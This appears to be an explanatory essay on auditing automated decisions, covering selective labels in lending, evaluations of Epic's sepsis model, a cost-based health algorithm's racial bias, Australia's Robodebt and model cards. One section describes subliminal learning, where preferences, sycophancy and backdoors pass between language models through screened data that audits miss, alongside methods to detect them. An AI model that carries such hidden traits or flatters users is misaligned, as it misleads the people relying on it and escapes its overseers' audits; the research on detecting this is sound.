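Suppose an auditor rereads the payslips for one refused loan application and finds that the model misread a figure. She can't tell from this whether the model misreads one payslip in ten or one in ten thousand, because a busy lender will eventually see such a case at either rate. An error rate is the number of wrong decisions divided by the total number of decisions. A complete log gives her the total, but to count or estimate the wrong decisions she needs ground truth, meaning evidence from outside the system of what the right answer was, for every decision or a fair sample of them.

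The log's file number lets her link a recommendation to later repayment records, and the version field separates the recommendations of credit-screen 4.2 from those of 4.1, which may have a different error rate.

### Accuracy, calibration and differences between groups

Accuracy is the share of a system's outputs that were right. If a clerk rereads the payslips of 1,000 applicants and finds that the model read 900 sets correctly, its accuracy on that task is 90%. An average like this can hide a large difference between groups:

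| Applicants | Number | Read correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One job | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| Several jobs | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

With 200 people in the smaller group, its 70% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so luck can't explain the gap. The auditor can make this comparison only for groups that someone recorded. If the lender never asks applicants about their ethnicity, its log can't show whether the model makes more mistakes for one ethnic group than for another.

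Calibration applies to systems that give probabilities. A model that gives each of 500 borrowers a 10% chance of default is well calibrated at that level if about 50 of them default. If 100 do, the default rate is twice the model's estimate. A single loan can't show this, since a borrower with a 10% risk may default or repay. Even a perfectly calibrated model may not help a lender choose between borrowers, because it could give all of them the average risk.

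### Refusals have no repayment record

A clerk can reread any payslip but can't look up whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In their bail example, a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases him. Kleinberg and colleagues faced the same problem when they compared judges' bail decisions with a model's predictions in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medical researchers have known a version of it as verification bias since at least 1983. It arises in medicine because doctors order the definitive test only for some patients.

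Suppose the lender has 10,000 applicants and counts a decision as right if it approved someone who would repay or refused someone who wouldn't:

| Decision | Applicants | Would repay | Would not repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 6,000 | 5,700 | 300 |
| Refuse | 4,000 | Unknown | Unknown |

Of the lender's 6,000 borrowers, 5,700 repaid, so 95% of its approvals were right. The lender can't claim the same rate for all 10,000 decisions, because that figure leaves out the 4,000 refusals. If all the refused applicants would have repaid, only the 5,700 good loans were right decisions, or 57%. If none would have, 9,700 decisions were right, or 97%. A more detailed log would not narrow this range, because it still couldn't show whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

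Assumptions can reduce the uncertainty about how often a system is right. For example, an analyst might assume that refused loan applicants would have repaid as often as similar applicants who were approved. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), a paper on credit scoring, explains that this works when approval depended only on recorded attributes. It fails if staff also used unrecorded information that predicts repayment, such as how an applicant behaved in an interview. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) raises the same problem for judges, who may know things about a defendant that are missing from the data given to an algorithm.

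A more cautious analyst can assume a range of repayment rates for the refused applicants. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops methods for calculating such bounds when unrecorded factors influenced past decisions. Suppose 80% of similar approved applicants repaid, and the analyst assumes that between 50% and 80% of the refused applicants would have repaid. Then between 800 and 2,000 refusals were right, and the share of right decisions is between 65% and 77%. This range is much narrower than 57% to 97%, but only because of the analyst's assumption.

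Lakkaraju and colleagues compare a model with human decision-makers using a method they call contraction, which relies on some people being more lenient than others. Suppose two loan officers receive similar applicants, 100 each. The lenient officer approves 80 and the strict one approves 60. The analyst takes the lenient officer's 80 loans, all of which have known outcomes, and removes the 20 that the model scores as riskiest. If four of the remaining 60 borrowers defaulted, against six of the strict officer's 60, the model's selection was better at the same approval rate. With so few loans, the difference could easily be luck, so a real comparison needs far more. The method also can't assess applicants whom even the lenient officer refused.

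The gap does more damage if the lender retrains its model on the log. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, give a deliberately extreme example. In lending terms, every applicant would repay, but the model refuses nine in ten because they belong to a type it scores badly. The log contains outcomes only for the other tenth, all of whom repay. Retraining on those records makes the model favour the type it already accepts as strongly as its settings allow, whereas retraining on everyone's outcomes would have led it to accept everybody.

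### Lending to 200 people the model would refuse

The lender can get the missing evidence by making some of the loans. It picks 200 of the 4,000 applicants marked for refusal at random, lends to them on the usual terms and waits. Suppose 120 repay:

```
refusals that were wrong   = 120 / 200                          = 60%
standard error             = sqrt(0.6 x 0.4 / 200)              = 3.5 points
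95% interval               = 53% to 67%

right decisions            = (5,700 + 0.40 x 4,000) / 10,000    = 73%
95% interval               = 70% to 76%
```

The range has shrunk from 40 percentage points to six, and this assumes only that the 200 were a random sample. If officers had picked the most promising 200, the experiment would have made the model look too strict.

These test loans are expensive. Eighty of the 200 borrowers default, so the lender loses money and 80 people end up with debts they can't pay. *Hidden Tails* (2026) proposes ranking possible observations by how much uncertainty each removes per unit of cost. The lender might therefore make more of its test loans for small amounts, or among borderline applicants. But it would have to weight the results to allow for this, and small loans may provide little evidence of whether the same people would repay large ones.

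At least one lender has done something similar. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) uses 59,593 applications to Kreditech, a German company that made very small consumer loans. Kreditech's model accepted 39,579 applicants and rejected 18,047, and the company lent to the other 1,967 without scoring them. The unscored group defaulted 1.7 times as often as the accepted group.

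That group included people whom the model would have accepted. If it had the same mix as the scored applicants, the model would have accepted about 69% of it, and those people would have defaulted at the ordinary rate. The other 31% must then have defaulted about 3.2 times as often to produce the overall figure of 1.7. The model's decisions were therefore related to actual default risk, but many of its refusals could still have been wrong. If 10% of accepted borrowers defaulted, about 32% of rejected applicants would have defaulted, and the other two thirds would have repaid.

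### Epic's first sepsis model

In hospitals, researchers can often find out what happened to a patient regardless of what a model predicted. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software is used in more than half of US hospitals, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

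Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) at the University of Michigan tested the Epic Sepsis Model against their hospital's records. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports that the study covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. The main measure was the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63, according to IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an account from the university's health policy institute. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It also missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, as Jercich's *Research suggests Epic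 Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports.

The study also shows why accuracy is a poor measure for a rare condition. Taking "nearly one in five" as 18%, the published figures imply roughly this for every 1,000 hospitalisations:

```
alerts                      180, of which 12% right   = 22 right, 158 false
sepsis without an alert     about twice the 22 caught = 44
no sepsis and no alert      1,000 - 180 - 44          = 776

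accuracy of the model       (22 + 776) / 1,000        = 80%
accuracy if it never alerts (1,000 - 66) / 1,000      = 93%
```

A model that never raised an alert would be more accurate than this one but useless. Researchers therefore usually report how many cases a model detected and how many of its alerts were correct.

Epic disputed the study, partly over what counts as sepsis and when it starts. Epic had developed the model using cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and it dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a definition closer to that of the US public health agency, the CDC, and of Medicare, the public insurance programme. They also left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the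 clinically meaningful one.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed how much the timing matters. They evaluated the same model on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, changing only which predictions counted:

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Alerts that were right | Sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
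| Those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The model used clinicians' orders as inputs, so its score could rise because a doctor had already suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics. In 85% of sepsis cases, some sign of treatment came before the patient met the criteria. An evaluation that counts scores from after the order credits the model for a suspicion the doctor already had. The comparison in the last row is slightly unfair to the model, which has less data early in a stay. Still, a warning is most useful before anyone has acted, and at that point the model's ranking was no better than chance.

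### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 emergency and inpatient encounters at four US health systems that had each made that adjustment. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. It fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, for predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The second version therefore clearly reduces the weakness that Kamran and colleagues had found.

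The results still varied by hospital. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one hospital system needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could miss many patients or give its staff too many alerts. Even at the right threshold, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The study also excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using their scores. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases, for which the model could give no reliable warning.

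Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the unadjusted second version on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. They first used one score per patient, taking the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUROC of 0.86. When they instead checked hour by hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. The second method is closer to the experience of a nurse who has to answer each alert. Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop in a similar comparison, perhaps because their hospitals had adjusted the model.

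Tuttle and colleagues also found large differences by age, although results were similar for men and women and across racial groups:

| Age | Sepsis cases caught | Patients without sepsis who triggered an alert | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 35% | 0.8% | 0.87 |
| 34 to 69 | 59% | 9% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 67% | 32% | 0.75 |

The model misses more sepsis cases among younger patients and raises more false alarms about older ones, so neither group gets the performance that the overall figures suggest. The overall score of 0.86 also overstates how well the model works for older patients. Sepsis was ten times as common among them as among the youngest, so a model can score well partly by ranking older patients above younger ones. That doesn't help a doctor on a geriatric ward, who needs the model to distinguish between older patients.

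### What chart review adds to hospital logs

The hospitals' logs supplied the scores, times, orders and laboratory results, which software used to identify the patients who had sepsis. Wong and colleagues, for instance, counted a patient as having sepsis only if the records showed signs of failing organs, a culture order and at least two doses of antibiotics. This method avoided the need to read 227,091 charts, but a patient whose infection no doctor noticed or treated would count as having no sepsis. If the model missed that patient too, the study would count its prediction as correct.

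Doctors have to read charts to find out how good such labels are. In *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong*, two physicians independently classified 500 cases and then settled their disagreements. Hospital billing and administrative codes had caught only 5% to 15% of the sepsis cases they found. A definition computed from the detailed electronic record caught 84%, and its most common error was missing that a patient was on oxygen. Searching the notes for the word "sepsis" would also miss many cases. In a review of 10,334 charts, *Think sepsis, write sepsis, code sepsis* found that only 29% of the cases without the relevant code had the condition named anywhere in the chart.

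A faulty label can make a perfect model look inaccurate. According to *The future of healthcare‐associated infection surveillance*, the CDC's automated definition catches 70% of true sepsis cases, and 70% of the cases it marks are truly sepsis. Suppose a model flagged every patient with sepsis and nobody else. Measured against that definition, the model would seem to catch only 70% of cases, and 30% of its alerts would look false.

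Patients who triggered no alert are like the 4,000 refused loans, except that a doctor can go back and read their charts. *Automated electronic medical record sepsis detection in the emergency department* evaluated an early alert system in 2012. The reviewers read the chart for every alert, plus a random sample of 300 charts from the more than 18,000 patients who had triggered none. A sample of that size is better at ruling out a high miss rate than a low one. If the reviewers had found no sepsis in the 300 charts, the true rate could still plausibly have been as high as 1%, or about 180 missed patients.

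### When the system changes its own results

An alert can also change the outcome that researchers later use to judge it. If it prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, the patient is more likely to meet a definition of sepsis that includes those orders, and the alert looks right. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model came into use, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. Tuttle and colleagues avoided the problem because their hospitals did not show the model's scores to anyone treating patients.

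When alerts work, the records can instead make a model look less accurate than it is. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 50 of whom would have a complication without treatment. Doctors respond and prevent 30 of the complications. The records then show complications in 20 of the 100 patients, so only 20% of the alerts look right instead of 50%, even though the model's predictions are the same. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, warn that hospitals could abandon effective models for this reason.

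Their correction adds the prevented cases back. If the model reduced complications by 30 per 1,000 patients, and 100 per 1,000 triggered an alert:

```
corrected share of right alerts  =  observed share + prevented rate / alert rate
                                 =  0.20 + 0.03 / 0.10
                                 =  0.50
```

The formula uses the number of complications prevented, which the log doesn't contain. Ansari and colleagues estimate it from the effect of the treatment, which requires data on everything that influenced both who got treated and how patients fared. They have tested the method only in simulations. A hospital could measure the effect more directly by withholding alerts from randomly chosen patients, but withholding them may put those patients at risk once doctors rely on the alerts.

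A lender can also influence its own results. If it charges more interest to borrowers it rates as risky, some may default because of the higher payments, and the log will then seem to confirm the rating.

### When the applicants change

An error rate describes the people and period it was measured on. In the payslip example, the model read 95% of sets correctly for applicants with one job and 70% for those with several. If people with several jobs grow from a fifth of applicants to half, overall accuracy falls from 90% to 82.5%, even though accuracy within each group stays the same. Engineers call this kind of change drift. The relationship between the inputs and the outcome can also drift, for instance if a recession makes borrowers at every income level default more often.

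The lender can detect the first kind of drift quickly, because the log holds every application and the lender can count the applicants with several jobs each month. A recession's effect on repayment is harder to detect, because the same application now carries a different risk and the lender has to wait for outcomes to see it. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* proposes checking predictions continuously as new results arrive, since a validation only shows how a model performed at one point in time.

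The final result of a five-year loan may come long after the lender has replaced the model. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests monitoring an earlier outcome as a warning sign, such as survival at five days for a model that predicts survival at 30 days. The lender could count borrowers who miss a payment in the first six months. To check refusals the same way, it would need to make a few new test loans every year, because rejected applicants have no payments to track.

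## Which faults leave a complete and orderly record?

Suppose the lender's log is complete and accurate, and every recommendation in it can be reproduced exactly. An investigator could read all of it and still miss a serious fault, because the log starts after somebody has chosen the model, what it predicts and the rule it applies. If one of those choices was bad, the system can carry it out thousands of times without error.

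### Predicting cost instead of need

Many US health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so software scores patients and picks out those at highest risk. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these tools.

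At the hospital they studied, patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically, and those above the 55th went to their own doctors for consideration. The researchers took the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They compared each score with the patient's medical costs and health in the year it was meant to predict:

| Patients with similar scores | Black patients | White patients |
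|---|---|---|
| Average cost over the year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic illnesses, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score predicted cost about equally accurately for both groups, but it was badly skewed as a measure of illness. At the same score, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses, as well as worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia.

The developer had trained the algorithm to predict what a patient would cost, and health systems used it to identify patients who needed care. Sicker people cost more on average, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to care, such as transport and work, and to differences in how doctors and patients interact. Whatever the reasons, an accurate forecast of cost will rank a Black patient below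 an equally sick White one.

A log of these scores could have been perfect, with the right model version and insurance claims, and a replay would have given the same scores. The log would also have shown that the algorithm did not use race, because the developer had left it out. Even comparing predictions with outcomes would have been reassuring if the hospital had used cost as the outcome.

To estimate the harm, the researchers simulated swapping healthier White patients above the 97th percentile for sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That simulation used illnesses the patients turned out to have, which no algorithm knows in advance. The researchers therefore also trained three new predictors in the same way, changing only the target, and looked at the top 3% of scores from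 each:

| Target | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predict costs and illness reasonably well, so a developer could have defended any of them as accurate. But the choice of target nearly doubled the share of Black patients.

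The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Changing the target to a combination of health and cost, while keeping the same inputs and training process, reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

### A debt computed correctly and not owed

Australia's Robodebt scheme used no machine learning, and its fault was in a rule that people had written. From 2015, the Department of Human Services used the scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a financial regulator's overview of the official inquiry, the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging", which spread a person's annual income evenly over the year, although the benefit depended on what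 the person earned each fortnight.

Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above $150. A man earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. He then loses his job, earns nothing for 13 fortnights, and claims the full benefit for each of them.

```
income for the year        13 x $2,000                      = $26,000
average per fortnight      $26,000 / 26                     = $1,000
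benefit at that income     $600 - 0.50 x ($1,000 - $150)    = $175
debt by averaging          13 x ($600 - $175)               = $5,525

income while claiming      $0 in every fortnight
benefit due                $600 a fortnight, as paid
debt actually owed         $0
```

The annual income figure and the arithmetic are both correct. Averaging gives the right answer for anyone who earns the same amount every fortnight, so a tester who tried only steady earners would have found no fault. Averaging gives the wrong answer for people who work part of the year and claim for the rest.

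The wording of the log matters a little here, because the $1,000 is correct as an average but false as the man's income for a fortnight in which he was unemployed. If the log recorded it as his income for that fortnight, a payslip or a letter from his employer could show that the entry was false.

Officials also had papers about whether averaging was legal, but not all in one place. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, reports the Royal Commission's findings. A Human Services minute of June 2014 outlined the scheme and did not identify legislation as a barrier. The Department of Social Services separately took legal advice, which concluded in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The commission found no evidence that anyone gave Human Services this advice at the time. An auditor with Human Services' complete records might therefore have found a planning document and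 no legal objection.

A former Social Services director told the commission the advice was "as definitive as I've ever seen", according to SBS, the Australian broadcaster. InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023) reports that Mark Gladman, a senior lawyer at Human Services, also raised concerns in 2017.

That September, Social Services' lawyers sought advice to justify averaging while its lawfulness was in question, as Neilson (2023) reports in *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*. From then on, a log's legal advice field could have been filled in, but that would not have shown whether the advice was any good. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the departmental advice on averaging "about as lame as you can get".

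The scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it until November 2019, when it announced that it would no longer raise debts based on averaging alone. The scheme recovered more than $750 million from nearly 400,000 people. The Royal Commission, set up in 2022, examined evidence from both departments and could compare the June minute with the November advice. According to APO's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a policy library's summary, averaging as the scheme used it was inaccurate and did not comply with the law.

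### Number lists that pass on a preference

Somebody chose the cost target and the averaging rule, so an investigator could find both in design documents. A model can also acquire a tendency that nobody chose. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data with no visible connection to that trait.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. Software discards any answer containing anything but numbers and separators. A "student" copy of the same original model then trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction about cats. In some cases, the student names cats as its favourite animal much more often than it did before training.

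A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has only two adjustable weights, *a* and *b*, which both start at zero. Its fondness for cats equals *b*, and the numbers it writes depend on *a* + 0.5*b*. Someone makes the teacher love cats by raising *b* to 1, which also shifts its numbers by 0.5. The student trains only to match those numbers. Training changes each weight in proportion to its influence on the output, so *a* moves twice as far as *b*:

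| | *a* | *b* (fondness for cats) | Numbers (*a* + 0.5*b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Student after training | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The student now matches the teacher's numbers exactly and has a fifth of its fondness for cats. If the student's numbers had depended on *a* − 0.5*b* instead, the same training would have lowered *b* to −0.2, so it matters that the two models start out the same. Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that if teacher and student share their starting weights, a small enough training step on anything the teacher produces moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it.

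### When the effect appears

Results from later experiments differ on how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it fragile. When they trained students with LoRA, which adjusts a small add-on instead of all of a model's weights, the effect was weak if the add-on was too small or too large. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. In one set-up, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when those instructions matched the ones used in training, but in only 13% with no instructions, not far above the original model's 9%.

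Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, so the effect isn't purely a product of LoRA. They also tested pairs of models that had less in common. For each pair they counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than every comparison student trained on ordinary numbers:

| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison | Median rise among those, in percentage points |
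|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

In the last row, Tang and colleagues counted 774 students above every comparison, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 229. So transfer between unrelated models did occur in their tests, but it was usually tiny. That may be why *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), which looked at the average rate for three animals, found no transfer between two model families.

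Inherited traits can be more serious than a favourite animal. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that learned skills can transfer, and so can backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. But most of the evidence on subliminal learning comes from preferences in small models, and none of these experiments tested whether an inherited trait would change something like a loan decision.

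### Training records and what they miss

If the lender had trained credit-screen 4.2 partly on another model's output, a careful training record would list every file and its hash. An auditor could read all the files and find only numbers or ordinary loan summaries.

The preference does leave a trace in the data, but a reader would not recognise it. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in their order. In one family of models, students still acquired 40% to 92% of the original preference. Much of the preference in that family therefore depended on how often each number appeared. In another family, students acquired only 5% to 36%. An auditor could measure these frequencies, but she would also have to know what they would be without the preference and what a difference meant.

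Removing suspicious words doesn't reliably help either. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) describes student models trained to match a teacher model's probabilities for each next word, except for the name of a company that the teacher favoured. The students' probability of producing that name still rose to 40% on average, about 2,500 times its earlier level, because the teacher had also raised the probabilities of related words. In a test of sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong), students acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect, and four kinds of audit missed it.

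Madl concludes that, for traits like this one, the provenance of the training process is more useful than any check of the finished model. The most useful entry in the lender's training record may therefore be the name and version of the teacher model. The entry will not help until someone discovers that the teacher favours applicants from a certain employer, but the lender can then identify at once which of its models learned from it.

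Researchers have begun to look for unknown traits. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) use one teacher to produce data for several unrelated tasks, then train a separate copy of the same original model on each task's data. The weight changes that serve a particular task should differ between copies, while those that carry a trait the teacher passes on every time should be similar. Their method finds the most consistent change and exaggerates it until the model mentions the trait in answers to unrelated questions. The researchers recovered animal preferences this way without specifying what to look for.

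The method always returns some direction of change, even if there is no trait, so a person has to interpret the result. It also needs the weights from several training runs. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports identifying such traits from a single student's weight changes, without the training data. Both methods find their evidence in the weights, so a lender that kept its training files but deleted the earlier weights would have lost the more useful evidence.

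### Information that nobody put in the file

A decision can also go wrong because the system never received a relevant fact. Suppose the loan applicant told a clerk that she could offer her car as security. The application form has no box for this, so the clerk doesn't write it down. The model correctly finds no offer of security in the file and recommends refusal. Under section 7 of the lender's policy, the offer would have lifted the automatic refusal, but an investigator would learn of the offer only by talking to the applicant or the clerk.

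An omission is easier to find when there is a list of what the file should contain. If the policy requires three payslips and the file contains two, software can flag the gap. But the people who design a form without a box for security may also leave security off the list.

The other cases also had missing inputs. Robodebt's calculation used a year's income, but the benefit depended on each fortnight's. The health algorithm used insurance claims, which recorded diagnoses, procedures and costs, but not the blood pressure readings and laboratory results that Obermeyer and colleagues used to show how ill the patients were. The hospital held that evidence in its health records, which were separate from the system that produced the scores.

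Adding those readings might not have solved the problem while the algorithm still predicted cost. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the same algorithm and examines how the choice of inputs matters when the target is only a stand-in. An extra input can improve the prediction of the stand-in but make the decision worse. For example, if patients who live far from a clinic see doctors less often, distance will help predict their lower costs, and the algorithm will move them further down the list even though they are just as ill.

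### Whether good records helped

Defenders of detailed logging can reply that records made some of these faults much easier to find once somebody asked the right question, and the health algorithm is strong evidence for this. Obermeyer and colleagues had its inputs, scores and target, plus the patients' later costs and health, which they say researchers rarely get. With the scores alone, they could have shown that the algorithm selected few Black patients but not why. The manufacturer then used its own national data to confirm the problem and measure the improvement from a new target. Still, the researchers themselves raised the question of whether cost was a fair measure of need, and nothing in the scores would have prompted it.

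For subliminal learning, the reply holds for only some records. Lists of training files help very little, even if an investigator suspects something is wrong. She has something to test if she has the saved weights and records of which model taught which. For the missing offer of security, she can confirm from the log that the model never received it, but only after somebody mentions the car.

Robodebt is the hardest case for defenders of provenance logs. Records of how the department calculated each debt would have let it list every debt based on averaging alone, which would have helped it decide whom to repay. The papers from 2014 also helped the Royal Commission establish what officials knew and when. But Social Services had already asked the right question, whether averaging was lawful, before the scheme began, and it had the answer on file for five years before the government stopped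 the practice.

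## What do model cards and human approvals add?

Robodebt's income averaging conflicted with written legal advice, but one department held the advice and another calculated the debts. An investigator with both the advice and the calculations could have seen the conflict. An investigator can make a similar comparison for an AI model if its model card states its intended use and the log shows its actual use.

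*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a card of one or two pages for every released model. The card has nine sections: basic details such as the version, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. Under intended use, the developer also lists out-of-scope uses, an idea Mitchell and colleagues took from warning labels on food and toys. They wanted people affected by a model to be able to use its card when seeking remedies, so the loan applicant is one of the intended readers.

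### A card that excludes credit decisions

Suppose the lender made credit-screen 4.2 by training a general-purpose model, Alder 2, on its own past files. Alder 2's developer published a card:

| Card for Alder 2 | Log entry for file 20817 | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use: answering questions about business documents | Model recommended refusing a loan | Doubtful |
| Out of scope: decisions about credit, jobs or housing | The same | Excluded by name |
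| Read 96% of payslip figures correctly, on typed payslips in English | Two payslips, stored with their hashes | The 96% is relevant if these are typed and in English |
| Version: Alder 2 | Version: credit-screen 4.2 | No match without a training record |

The first obstacle is that the log contains only the lender's name for the model (last row), so the investigator won't find the right card unless the lender also recorded which model it started from.

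Once she finds it, the exclusion gives her reason to question the method, but it doesn't show that this refusal was wrong, since the applicant's debts would still reach 46% of her income. The developer may have excluded credit because tests went badly, because it never ran any, or because its lawyers were cautious. Whatever the reason, the lender can't rely on the developer's tests to show that the model judges credit well. It needs results for credit-screen 4.2 on applicants like its own, and without them nobody has shown that the method is valid. Good results would make the exclusion matter much less, because the extra training made credit-screen 4.2 a different model from the developer's.

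A model card that listed credit screening as an intended use wouldn't show that the decision was sound either. Hospitals used Epic's first sepsis model for its intended purpose, but it did much worse on Michigan's patients than in the test results Epic had published.

Mitchell and colleagues also want developers to report results for combinations of groups. Suppose a card lists 80% accuracy for men, women, Black applicants and White applicants. If the four combinations of race and gender are equally common, the model could still be right for 90% of White women and Black men but only 70% of White men and Black women, so the 80% figure would be wrong for all four combinations.

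### What developers leave blank

These comparisons are possible only if developers fill in the cards. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed the 32,111 cards on Hugging Face in October 2022. Fewer than half of the site's models had a card, though those models accounted for about 90% of downloads. Of these cards, 74% had a section on training, 17% had one on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation. For the 100 most popular models, the figures were 39% for limitations and 47% for evaluation. Only 8% of the sections on uses described misuse or out-of-scope uses.

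Model-building tools automatically wrote about 85% of the environmental impact sections in model cards. A tool can't do the same for limitations, because somebody has to find them first. Writing them up takes less time than finding them. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models in about 40 minutes each, and weekly downloads of those models rose moderately.

Later studies counted different things in different samples. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 cards on Hugging Face. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covered the site's 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026. *Learning From the Best* (2026) looked closely at 18 popular cards.

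| Study | What it looked for | Share of models or cards |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, 100 most popular models | A section on limitations | 39% |
| *AI Transparency Atlas* | Out-of-scope uses | About 60% |
| Chae and colleagues | Any safety-specific field | 75% |
| Chae and colleagues | A policy on acceptable uses | 21% |
| *Learning From the Best* | Anything on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse | 67% (12 of 18) |

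The higher figures in recent studies may partly reflect easier tests, since a single sentence can be enough for a card to pass a keyword search. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often contain general disclaimers, such as "may generate harmful content", without describing any test or observed failure. They also found that developers rarely disclose in a standard way which other models shaped their own, the link the lender's investigator needed. Popularity did not predict how much a developer had documented.

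*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used software to turn the public information on 97,940 models into standard machine-readable inventories. Every inventory had the required fields, but the fields for limitations and responsible use were mostly thin or missing. Software that compared each log entry with the model's documentation would therefore have little information about limitations or responsible use to check against.

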